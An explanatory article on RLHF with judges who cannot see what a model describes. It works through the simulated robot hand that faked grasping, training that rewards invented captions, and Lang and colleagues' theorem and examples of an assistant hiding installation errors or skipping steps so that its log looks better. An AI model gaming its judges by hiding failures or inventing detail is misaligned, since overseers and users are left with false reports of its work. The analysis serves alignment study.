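# Training AI on feedback from judges who cannot see what the AI is describing

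## What does it mean for a judge not to see what the model sees?

Developers train many AI models on ratings of what the models write. When a model's job is to describe something, such as a photograph, a long document or the steps it took to finish a task, a rating is most useful if the person giving it can compare the description with the thing itself, but often they cannot. A blind person who photographs a kitchen counter and asks an app what is on it gets back a paragraph they cannot check against the photograph. If the app then asks for a score out of five, the score can reflect how clear and detailed the paragraph was and whether it fits what the person already knows about the kitchen, but it cannot directly reflect whether the mug in the photograph is blue.

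In the diary study *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), blind and low-vision participants rated an app built on a multimodal model, a language model that also takes images as input. Across the 48 diary entries that included a survey, they gave it an average of 4.15 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.75 for trust. An earlier diary study, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), found lower ratings for earlier apps, with averages of 2.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 2.43 out of 4 for trust. It also scored accuracy separately, which is sensible because satisfaction can rise when descriptions become more accurate or when they read better, and satisfaction ratings alone do not show which.

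### How ratings become training

The *policy* is the model in training. It receives a *source* and writes about it. The source may be an image, a document, a record of actions or some state of the world. The *judge* scores what the policy writes, and may be a person, another model or an automatic metric.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known way of turning judgements into training. People first compare samples of the policy's output. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which predicts the score a person would give. The reward model scores new output from the policy, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy towards whatever scored well. Developers use a reward model because people are slow. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that a person had to review only around 0.1% of the system's behaviour in the joint work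 by OpenAI and DeepMind that set the pattern for RLHF.

Reward models usually rest on a simple assumption about how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model. If description A has the score r(A) and description B the score r(B), a judge prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give even odds, and a one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance of being chosen. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that best explain the judges' choices. The photograph can affect those scores only by influencing the judges, so if they didn't see it, the scores reflect how the two descriptions compare for someone who hasn't seen it.

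Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, raises the probability of the answer people preferred relative to the one they rejected. This makes training simpler, but it uses the same comparisons, so it doesn't help when the judge lacked the source.

Replacing the human judge with an AI model does not necessarily solve the problem either. A language model that accepts only text cannot check a caption against a photograph. The replacement is tempting because it is much cheaper. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts the price of a single human preference judgement at a dollar or more, and one from an AI model at less than a cent.

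Both RLHF and DPO also penalise drift, which is how far the policy's output has moved from that of the model it started as. The main reason is that a reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it was trained on. A policy that drifts too far produces text unlike anything the judges compared, and the reward model may give high scores to rubbish. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and plausible-looking mathematics with badly wrong answers among the signs that training has gone too far. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

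In theory, the ideal policy gives each description a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Two descriptions with the same score therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as before training. If one description scores β higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 2.7. A strong penalty limits how far training can push the policy towards high scores, but it doesn't affect whether the judge gave those scores to the right descriptions.

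### Three ways to lack the source

In the simplest case, the judge never sees the source. When ChatGPT reads web pages to answer a question, the user can rate the answer thumbs up or thumbs down without having seen what the model read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with this example of partial observation, in which the judge has access to only part of what happened, and builds a formal model of it. OpenAI used such ratings as an additional reward signal in training an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT too eager to flatter, according to its post-mortem, *Expanding on sycophancy*.

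A judge can also have the source but no time to read it. Suppose a software agent leaves a log of several thousand lines, and a rater has a few minutes to decide whether the agent's closing report is fair. The rater can open the whole log but will leave most of it unread. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that limits on time, attention or care can amount to partial observation even when full information is available. They also point out that raters often earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to work less carefully.

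Other judges see only a stand-in for the source. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs graphics software on a user's computer by typing commands. The user cares about the state of the machine but sees only the text on the terminal, and the assistant can discard error messages before they appear there. A screen without errors is then consistent with a failed installation, or with the assistant never having touched the machine. If the user reads a clean screen optimistically, they will rate it above one that shows an error, and training will favour hiding errors.

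The policy can tamper with some stand-ins but not others. It produces part of the terminal text itself. It cannot change a reference caption, which a person wrote for a photograph in advance and which a metric compares with the policy's caption. However, the reference caption omits whatever its author did not think to mention.

Fixing one of these conditions can easily create another. If a rater judging a summary is given the 300-page document behind it, they have the source but no time to read it. A ten-page digest saves time, but the rater is then relying on a substitute whose accuracy someone else has to vouch for.

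### Not seeing and not understanding

Not seeing the source is a different problem from lacking the skill to judge it. Someone without medical training who is shown a chest X-ray and a model's report on it has the whole source but still cannot tell whether the report is accurate. A radiologist who receives only the report cannot tell either, but could with the X-ray. One way to distinguish the two problems is to imagine the most skilled judge possible, with the same view and the same few minutes. If even that judge could not tell a true description from a false one, the problem is lack of access to the source.

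Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction. They class partial observation, along with mistakes from haste or inattention, as "tractable", meaning that better-run RLHF could address it. They class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as "fundamental", because it persists even with perfect information and extended time, and because overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Among their evidence is a 2022 finding by Perry and colleagues that people miss security vulnerabilities that AI coding assistants introduce, where people can see the faulty code but don't recognise the fault.

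The difference determines what kind of help is useful. A judge who lacks the source may only need to see the photograph beside the caption, or to have more time with the document. More material won't help a judge who cannot assess what is already on the screen. The options then are to bring in an expert or to give the judge assistance that makes the question easier.

Some of these cases are hard or impossible to fix. Changing the rating form won't let a blind user see a photograph, some sources are private, and some states of the world leave no record to show a judge. Judges also often lack both the source and the expertise to understand it. A rater who hasn't read a commercial contract might not be able to follow it if given a copy. So if judges in an experiment see more and score no better, that doesn't prove the missing source was harmless.

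### The robot hand

The standard early example of a judge misled by a partial view involved no language. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents in video games and simulated robotics without a written reward function, using a method described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, and the agent learned from the reward model. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

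The primary account of the hand is in OpenAI's announcement of that work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned instead to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping ...". The animation in *Specification gaming*, by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), shows that the robot was simulated. Casper and colleagues credit the experiment to the 2020 article, which took it from the 2017 work.

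The source here was a three-dimensional scene, and the stand-in was a flat picture of it from one angle. From that angle, a hand closed around the ball looked much like a hand hovering in front of it. Evaluators preferred clips that looked like grasping, so the reward model learned to give such clips high scores, and the policy got those scores by hovering without grasping. This could happen without the policy representing the evaluators or their mistake in any way. The mistake also didn't come from a lack of skill, since anyone can tell whether a hand is holding a ball if they can look from the side.

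Two details of the method show how hard it is to catch such an error during training. The reward model in Christiano and colleagues' design took the agent's own observations and actions as input, while the person saw only a rendered clip. A reward model can therefore receive fuller information than the judges and still learn their mistake, because it is trained to reproduce their choices. The rating screen also offered a "can't tell" button, and the researchers left comparisons with that answer out of the training data. The button helps when judges know their view is inadequate, but a judge fooled by a convincing false grasp has no reason to press it.

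In a different failure from the same project, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth indefinitely instead of trying to win points. The researchers had stopped collecting human feedback early in training, and Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model was by then overestimating rewards in situations on which nobody had given feedback. More feedback can correct that kind of error, because a person watching the endless rally can see what is wrong with it. By contrast, people judging the hand again from the same camera would mostly have repeated their mistake.

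OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could estimate depth, and reports that this solved the problem. It gives no success rates from before or after the change, so the case is only an illustration. The fix was also unusually easy, because the researchers controlled the simulator, already knew what the hand was doing, and could make it visible to the evaluators with a few lines on the screen.

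## Why would such a judge reward invented detail?

A judge who sees both the source x and the description y gives a score r(x, y), which can depend on whether the description fits the source. Without the source, the score is r(y), so a caption that mentions a red bus gets the same score whether the photograph shows a bus or a beach.

If developers train without the penalty for drift, the policy with the highest average score puts all its probability on the top-scoring description. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the scores captured people's preferences perfectly. The top-scoring description at least changes from one photograph to the next when the judge can see them, but it is always the same when the judge can't. The highest-scoring policy then gives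 that one description for every photograph.

Developers normally do use the penalty, which changes the answer. Call the starting policy π₀ and the trained policy π. For each photograph, training tries to maximise the average score minus β times the drift, where the drift is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the descriptions that π produces. Rafailov and colleagues derive the ideal policy described earlier in a few short steps. Define

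π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With a little algebra, the quantity to maximise becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the drift of π from π*. The policy has no influence on Z(x), and drift is never negative and reaches zero only when the two policies are identical. So π* is the best policy.

Comparing two descriptions A and B of the same photograph makes Z(x) cancel:

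new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

The old odds depend on the photograph, because the starting model had already learned something about captioning. Training multiplies those odds by a factor that is the same for every photograph, so it adds no information about what is in the picture. The photograph still affects the new odds, but only through what the starting model already did with it.

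Real training only approximates this. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many algorithms in use optimise substitutes for this objective, so the formula is a guide to the direction and rough size of training's effect.

### A red bus passes a bakery

Suppose a policy can give street photographs only two captions, and the judge can't see the photographs. The judge gives 0.4 to "A street in a town", which is vague but always true, and 0.9 to "A red bus passes a bakery", which is specific. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, the gap of 0.5 divided by β is 5, and exp(5) is about 148. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the bus caption by about 148 on every photograph, whether or not it shows a bus.

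If the starting policy gave the bus caption 1% of the time on a photograph without a bus, training raises the odds of that caption from 1 to 99 to about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The average score on such photographs rises from 0.41 to 0.70, so anyone watching the scores would think training was going well.

If the judge can see the photograph, a false bus caption gets, say, 0.1, while a true one still gets 0.9. When there is no bus, the gap is now −0.3, so the odds of the bus caption fall about 20-fold and its probability drops from 1% to 0.05%. When there is a bus, the caption gains as much as before. The table also assumes that one street photograph in ten shows the bus and the bakery, and that the starting policy mentioned them half the time on those photographs.

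| Policy | Bus caption when the bus is there | Bus caption when it isn't | Share of bus captions that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 85% |
| Trained by a judge without the photograph | 99% | 60% | 16% |
| Trained by a judge with the photograph | 99% | 0.05% | over 99% |

Training with either judge makes the policy more specific when there is something specific to report, but training with the judge who can't see the photograph also makes the caption nearly worthless as evidence that the photograph shows a bus.

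The judge's preference in this example is mild. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 means that people choose the bus caption over the vague one about 62% of the time. Dividing by a small β can turn this mild preference into a large change in behaviour. With β at 0.5, the false caption's probability would rise only from 1% to 2.7%, but with β at 0.05 it would pass 99%. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries of forum posts, so ordinary settings could produce either a small or a large effect.

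When there are more captions to choose from, the formula also predicts which details the policy will invent. Among invented details with equal scores, the policy is most likely to add the one that had the highest probability under the starting model for that photograph, such as a bus on a street or a boat in a harbour. These errors are hard to notice because they fit the scene.

Access to the source helps only if it changes how the judge compares descriptions of it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an amount to the score that depends only on the input, such as a photograph, leaves the best policy unchanged. So a judge who looks at the photographs and gives every caption of a pretty one the same bonus, without checking the captions against the photographs, trains the same policy as a judge who never looked.

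### Does detail please the judge?

The example assumes that the judge rewards invented detail. The derivation doesn't favour invention over any other way of scoring well. If the judge had given 0.9 to "a street in a town" and 0.4 to the bus, the same arithmetic would have made the policy vaguer.

There is reason to expect such a judge to favor detail. Lambert reproduces a widely copied prompt for language models acting as judges, which lists "depth" and "level of detail" among the qualities to consider. The prompt also lists accuracy and includes an instruction to ignore length. But a judge with only the text can see how detailed an answer is, and can assess its accuracy only by whether it sounds right. People's measured preference for longer summaries also supports this expectation.

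Votes on answers with citations give some evidence of how judges treat details they may not check. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by models that search the web. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model that included features of the answers. A positive coefficient means that voters tended to choose answers with more of that feature. Length had a coefficient of 0.334 and the number of citations had one of 0.209. For some 800 conversations, they also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much. These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits. The preference for longer answers was less than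 half as strong when people wanted to look up a fact.

*SciArena* (2025), by contrast, reports that researchers voting on answers about scientific literature favoured citations that supported the claim and marked down irrelevant ones. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports mixed results. Participants in its experiment trusted an answer more if it had a citation than if it had none, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, and answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones.

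*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared votes by researchers with the choices of four language models on the same 12,249 pairs of answers. Only the researchers had access to the cited papers, although the models were instructed to assess accuracy and the "appropriate use of citations". A one-standard-deviation increase in how widely an answer spread its citations over different papers raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with the researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models. We would expect this if judges without sources rely on what they can see. But the two groups differ in much more than access, and the study didn't test the same models with the papers, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the missing sources.

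Model judges don't always prefer specific answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that language models used as judges differed most from people in their preferences on length and vagueness, and favoured vague answers more than people did. Training on feedback from such a judge could teach a model to write long answers that make few specific claims. Developers have to measure whether a given judge rewards specific claims.

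### A judge who discounts unlikely claims

A sensible judge who can't see the photograph won't accept every detail. Suppose the judge knows that a specific caption deserves 0.9 if true and 0.1 if false, and weights the two scores by how likely the caption seems to be true. A caption with probability p then scores 0.1 + 0.8p, which beats the vague caption's 0.4 only if p is above 37.5%.

If the judge thinks that one street photograph in ten shows a red bus passing a bakery, the bus caption scores 0.18, and training cuts its odds against the vague caption about ninefold. The AI stops inventing the bus, but it also mostly stops mentioning the bus when it is there. On photographs that do show it, the caption's probability falls from 50% to 10%. The caption "parked cars line a street", which the judge thinks is true nine times out of ten, scores 0.82. On a street with no cars, training raises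 that caption's probability from 1% to 40%.

So the policy learns to describe what the judge expects. It invents ordinary details and omits true ones that are surprising. This may serve a blind person badly when they ask about their kitchen, since a pan left on a lit burner is both unusual and the main thing they need to know.

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which develops written guidance for models that score answers, includes an instruction to treat "implausible or unsupported specifics as hallucinations". Its example is a claim that a software update gave the iPhone 6s Plus a 10x zoom. A judge who knows about phones can reject that claim, but general knowledge is much less useful for deciding whether the mug in a photograph the judge cannot see is blue.

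### Invention, omission and vagueness

A description can be true and still mislead its reader or tell them too little. Suppose a photograph shows a clean counter with a smoking pan behind it. A caption that puts a bowl of lemons on the counter is a fabrication. "A kitchen with a clean counter" is true but selective, and the reader will probably conclude that nothing is wrong. "A kitchen" is merely vague, and the reader knows that they have learned little.

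A judge with only the text can see that a caption is vague, but not that the lemons are missing from the photograph or the pan from the caption. Marking down vague captions is the obvious way to get more useful ones, but it pushes the policy towards invention and flattering selection as well as towards true detail where it has some to offer. Both invention and selection can produce what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, behaviour that scores better while making the judge overestimate its value more.

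Testing every claim in a caption against the photograph would catch the lemons, but "a clean counter" would pass. To find the pan, someone would have to ask what the caption had left out.

### Cheap talk

Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s. An informed *sender* tells an uninformed *receiver* something, and the receiver then acts in a way that affects them both. If the sender can send any message equally easily and the receiver can't verify it, economists call this *cheap talk*.

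Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given how the other behaves, the sender in effect divides the possible states of the world into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. Under further assumptions, the most informative equilibrium serves the receiver better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found and fixed errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct.

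A simple example shows why only coarse messages remain informative. A contractor inspects a roof whose condition is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The owner wants an accurate estimate of that number, but the contractor wants the owner's estimate to be 0.1 too high. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the owner's estimate and the one that side wants. If the owner believed exact figures, the contractor would add 0.1 to each. The owner would learn to subtract 0.1, the contractor would then add 0.2, and exact figures would stop being informative.

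The contractor can still convey some information with two words, "poor" for a roof below 0.3 and "sound" for one above it. An owner who hears "poor" estimates 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "sound" estimates 0.65. If the roof is exactly 0.3, the contractor would like the owner to think 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so neither word is better for the contractor. The contractor prefers "poor" for any worse roof and "sound" for any better one. If the bias is reduced to 0.02, as many as five grades can work, but if it is raised to 0.25 or more, the owner learns nothing from any message.

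A policy that benefits from a higher score no matter what the photograph shows is at the bad end of this range. If one message makes the receiver think best of the sender's work, such a sender will use it whatever the true state is, and a receiver who understands this will learn nothing from it.

### Evidence that a sender can withhold but not forge

The receiver does much better if the sender can't lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet or be imprecise, but any statement must be true, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven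 would have gained by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. Sellers know that buyers think this way, so they reveal the number.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. The salesman can always show everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full evidence would justify. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either. The salesman has in effect disclosed everything that matters.

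The result depends on strong conditions. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. The claims must also be verifiable, and Grossman gives "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" as an example of one that isn't. Milgrom also studies a buyer who can take in only k pieces of data from a larger set, and in the equilibrium he describes, the salesman shows the k most favourable. A rater with a few minutes to read a long log is in a similar position, except that Milgrom's buyer knows the selection is favourable and assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item shown.

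A judge who can't see the photograph or document being described can still rely on evidence the policy can't fake, such as an exact quotation that a program matches against the document. If the judge also expects a quotation for every important claim and counts a missing one against the policy, the policy is under pressure to disclose what it sees. Without that expectation, the policy can quote only the passages that help it.

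### Why a fixed reward model is a worse judge than these

In both theories, the sender's attempts to mislead fail because the receiver anticipates them. Sobel and Crawford's receiver knows how reports depend on the truth and interprets them accordingly. Grossman's buyer asks what a seller with a better box would have written, and Milgrom's buyer takes the salesman's motives into account.

A reward model that is trained once and then left fixed does none of this. In the bus example, training without the photograph cuts the share of true bus captions from 85% to 16%. A receiver who knew that would stop giving captions credit for mentioning a bus. The reward model still gives them 0.9, because it learned that score from comparisons people made before the policy changed. It doesn't adjust to omissions either. If the people who made those comparisons didn't mark a caption down for leaving out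 the stove, the reward model won't, so the policy never faces the pressure to disclose that sellers face in Grossman's example of unlabelled boxes.

The closest match in economics is a model with gullible receivers. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) let some receivers respond to messages by a fixed rule, such as simply believing them, as some investors may believe a stock analyst. The sender exaggerates, and the gullible receivers are wrong in a consistent direction. Sophisticated receivers can still infer the truth from the size of the claim, because in the equilibrium the paper describes, a better state always produces a bigger claim. Kartik and colleagues stress that this needs a scale with no upper limit. With a ceiling, the messages reveal the state fully only up to some threshold. Captions in the bus example run into something like a ceiling.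 There is nothing more impressive to say when the bus is real, so even a sophisticated reader can recover little from them.

Kartik and colleagues also consider senders who are penalized for lying, which likewise leads to exaggerated but informative messages. The penalty for drift works a little like this when the starting policy is mostly truthful, because it discourages moving probability to captions that policy rarely gave. However, the penalty does not depend on whether a caption is true. It discourages a shift to a rare but accurate caption just as much, and it protects any false claims that the starting policy already made often.

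The economists' senders understand the receiver and choose what to say, but a policy in training, like the one that controlled the robot hand, doesn't need to understand the receiver.

Developers can also update the reward model by asking people to compare the policy's newer captions. This helps if the judges have since learned that bus captions are usually wrong. But judges who can't see the photographs can't learn that from the captions alone. They would need evidence from another source, such as occasional audits against the photographs, or users who reach for the blue mug and find it missing. Even if the judges knew exactly how often each kind of claim was true, they would be in the position of the roof owner as long as they couldn't check any particular claim. They would no longer be fooled on average, but they would get only as much detail as the policy had no reason to distort.

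## What has been proved about feedback based on partial observation?

The judge's scores were given in the bus example, but Lang and colleagues derive them from what the judge believes. Their judge knows that part of the scene is out of view, guesses what is there and rates accordingly. This lets them prove results about how training changes a policy without assuming that the judge likes detail, brevity or anything else.

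### How good it looks and how good it is

In the paper's model, a policy's actions take the world through a sequence of states. For an assistant working at a terminal, the state includes which programs are on the machine and which installations have failed. Each state has a reward, which measures how much the judge would value it if they knew about it. The return G(s) of a run s is the sum of the rewards over the whole run.

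The policy sees the states, but the judge sees only an observation of each one, such as a line in a log. Write O(s) for everything the judge sees of run s. Two different runs can produce the same log, so a judge who reads log o has to form a belief B(s|o), which gives a probability to each run that might lie behind it. The judge then values the log at the average return under that belief:

V(o) = the sum, over all runs s, of B(s|o) × G(s).

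The judge compares two logs by using these values as the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. So this judge has clear values and averages correctly, and differs from the judge in the usual theory of RLHF only in having a limited view.

Standard RLHF ignores the limited view. The learning algorithm treats a choice between two logs as a choice between the two runs behind them, and looks for returns that would explain it. The Bradley–Terry formula can be run backwards, from choice probabilities to differences in score, so with unlimited comparisons the algorithm recovers the difference in V between any two logs. It therefore gives run s the score G_obs(s) = V(O(s)), plus a constant that has no effect on which policy is best. Training then maximises

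J_obs(π) = the average of G_obs(s) over the runs that policy π produces,

when the judge wanted it to maximise

J(π) = the average of G(s) over the same runs.

J measures how good the policy's runs are, and J_obs measures how good they look to the judge. Lang and colleagues argue that DPO leads to the same result.

### Overrating and underrating

The *overestimation error* of a run is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. Each policy has an average error of each kind, taken over its runs.

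Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures. Both definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best.

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and a higher J_obs.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and a lower J.

The second needs explaining, because correcting a judge who underrates you is normally good. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would give the advisor a more accurate picture of it but make the meeting less useful.

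Neither definition requires any intention to deceive.

### The theorem

Suppose that RLHF selects a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J. The theorem is that this policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is best by J but not by J_obs.

The proof is short. For any single run, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so

G_obs(s) − G(s) = overestimation error − underestimation error.

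Averaging both sides over a policy's runs gives

J_obs(π) − J(π) = average overestimation error − average underestimation error.

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the left-hand side is larger for the selected policy. The right-hand side must then be larger too, so the selected policy must have a higher average overestimation error or a lower average underestimation error. If its overestimation error is higher, it meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If its underestimation error is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its J is also lower.

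The theorem requires that a given state always produces the same observation. The proof above doesn't use this condition, but the earlier step does, because the learning algorithm doesn't recover G_obs exactly when observations are random. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that fully maximises the learned score. It assumes almost nothing about the belief B and holds even if B is unreasonable.

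In practice, developers don't fully maximise the score, because they penalise drift from the starting policy. But the last part of the proof applies to any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse. In the ideal case, a policy trained with the penalty always looks at least as good as the starting policy, because an unchanged policy would incur no penalty. So if such training makes a policy worse, it must also have made the judge overrate it more or underrate it less.

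The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it can't be used to predict whether there will be damage or how much. Overrating and bad choices also don't always occur together. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF selects the best available policy although the judge overrates it, and others in which it selects a poor policy that the judge underrates. In one of the latter, the best action looks the same as a terrible one, so a cautious judge never rewards it.

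### Hiding a failed installation

In the first of the two main examples, the assistant installs graphics software. It starts by installing the driver for a graphics card, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. If the assistant discards the error message from a failure, the user loses a further r, because they would rather have known about the failure.

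Suppose the log confirms the driver and contains nothing about CUDA. The assistant may have stopped after the driver, for a return of 1, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error, for a return of −4 − r. If the judge gives the hidden failure a probability of h, the silent log is worth

1 − h(5 + r)

to them. A log that shows the error is worth −4. Hiding errors therefore looks better than showing them whenever h is below 5/(5 + r).

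If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the judge has to be more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure before training favours showing errors. If r is 5, the threshold falls to 50%. With r at 1 and both h and the chance of success at 50%, the options compare as follows.

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | How good it is (J) | How good it looks (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
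| Attempts CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempts CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the last policy. Half of its attempts fail, and the judge overrates each hidden failure by 3, so the two columns differ by 1.5.

Making the judge more suspicious solves the problem here, but not if the installation is unlikely to succeed. Suppose it succeeds only 10% of the time. An open attempt is then worth −2.5 on average, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver. A judge with h at 90% is suspicious enough to make hiding errors unattractive, but also misreads an honest stop and values it at −4.4. The result is overjustification: RLHF selects the open attempt, which will probably fail but proves that the assistant has nothing to hide.

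When the chance of success is above zero but below one-third, RLHF does not reach the right policy for any value of h. An attempt with errors hidden produces either the same log as an honest stop or a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping.

### Paying to be believed

In the second example, the assistant has installed the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. From that point, success adds 5 to the user's payoff and failure subtracts 1. This time the default log shows errors but not successes, so a log without errors means either that NumPy was installed or that the assistant skipped it. The assistant can also switch on verbose logging, which confirms a success but adds clutter that lowers the user's payoff by r.

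If the installation succeeds more than one time in six, the best policy is to install NumPy with the default log, but RLHF never selects it. A judge who sees a silent log and believes with probability d that the installation succeeded scores it 5d. An assistant that skips NumPy gets that score every time, whereas one that installs it with the default log gets 5d only when the installation works, and −1 when it fails.

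The only real competitor to skipping is the verbose installation, which the judge sees for what it is. With a probability of success p, its average value is p(6 − r) − 1. So RLHF selects skipping if d is above

(p(6 − r) − 1)/5

and verbose logging if d is below it. With an even chance of success and r at 1, the threshold is 30%. A judge with more trust than that gets an assistant that leaves out NumPy and lets them assume it's there. A judge with less gets an assistant that installs it and fills the log with proof.

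Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds in simulations with an artificial judge. The results matched the formula in every case for the first example and in all but four for the second. The simulated judge was built to follow the model, so these results confirm the algebra but are not evidence of how people read logs.

The same pressures apply to events that the policy didn't cause. In another example, the run begins in a random state that the judge may not be able to identify. Depending on the rewards, RLHF can select a policy that gives up value either to conceal a bad start or to reveal a good one.

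### What a correct model of the judge's belief can recover

The problem arises partly because the learning algorithm relies on a false assumption about what the judge saw. If developers knew the judge's belief B exactly and built it into training, the algorithm would look for returns that, averaged under B, explain the judge's choices.

Often more than one set of returns fits the judge's choices. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to discard errors. The judge's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is. If the judge thinks they are equally likely, a reward of 10 for each and a reward of 20 for success with errors suppressed and 0 for success without both fit the choices perfectly. An algorithm that picks the second pair of rewards will train the assistant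 to suppress errors, even though its model of the judge is correct.

Lang and colleagues characterise exactly what remains unknown. Treat B as a matrix that turns the returns of all runs into the judge's values for all logs. Its *kernel*, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero for every log, and which therefore leaves the judge's choices as they were. Not all of these changes are possible, because a run's return has to be a sum of rewards for the states in it. Write im Γ for the set of return functions that meet this condition. The remaining *ambiguity* is then

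ker B ∩ im Γ,

the changes that belong to both sets. If it contains only zero, the judge's choices determine the returns up to a constant, as they do when the judge sees everything.

This happens in the NumPy example. The judge can't tell a skipped step from a quiet success, but other logs involve the same states and are unambiguous. Those logs determine the value of stopping after Python. The rest of the value the judge assigns to a silent log must then come from the chance that NumPy is there, and dividing that remainder by d gives the value of having NumPy.

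In a small experiment, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that used the correct belief. An artificial judge gave choice probabilities for 28 pairs of runs, and r was 1 throughout.

| Task | Chance of success | Judge's belief on seeing a silent log | Best policy | Standard RLHF selected | With the correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | Hidden failure: 50% | Attempt, show errors | Attempt, hide errors | Attempt, hide errors |
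| CUDA | 10% | Hidden failure: 90% | Stop | Attempt, show errors | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | Quiet success: 90% | Install quietly | Skip | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | Quiet success: 10% | Install quietly | Install verbosely | Install quietly |

The correct belief led to the best policy in three of four cases. The theory explains both NumPy results because the NumPy task has no ambiguity. Both CUDA cases remain ambiguous under the theory, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second one to luck.

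Modelling the judge's belief can make things worse. In one example, standard RLHF finds the best action, but some of the return functions that fit the judge's choices under the correct belief would favour a bad one. In another example, no way of voting would lead training to the better of two actions. Both actions usually lead to outcomes that look identical to the judge, but the better one occasionally leads to a third outcome that looks different. If the judge's votes favour the shared appearance, training selects the worse action because it always produces that appearance. If they favour the third outcome, the AI learns to go directly to that outcome instead.

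Nobody knows a real judge's belief exactly, so it matters how much an error in B would distort the inferred returns. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity and the assumed belief is off by a sufficiently small amount ρ, the error in the inferred returns is at most ρ times the size of the returns times a fixed factor. This factor depends on how well B separates different returns. It can be very large when two sets of returns lead to almost the same choices, so the bound is weak for tasks that are nearly ambiguous.

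### Beliefs about features

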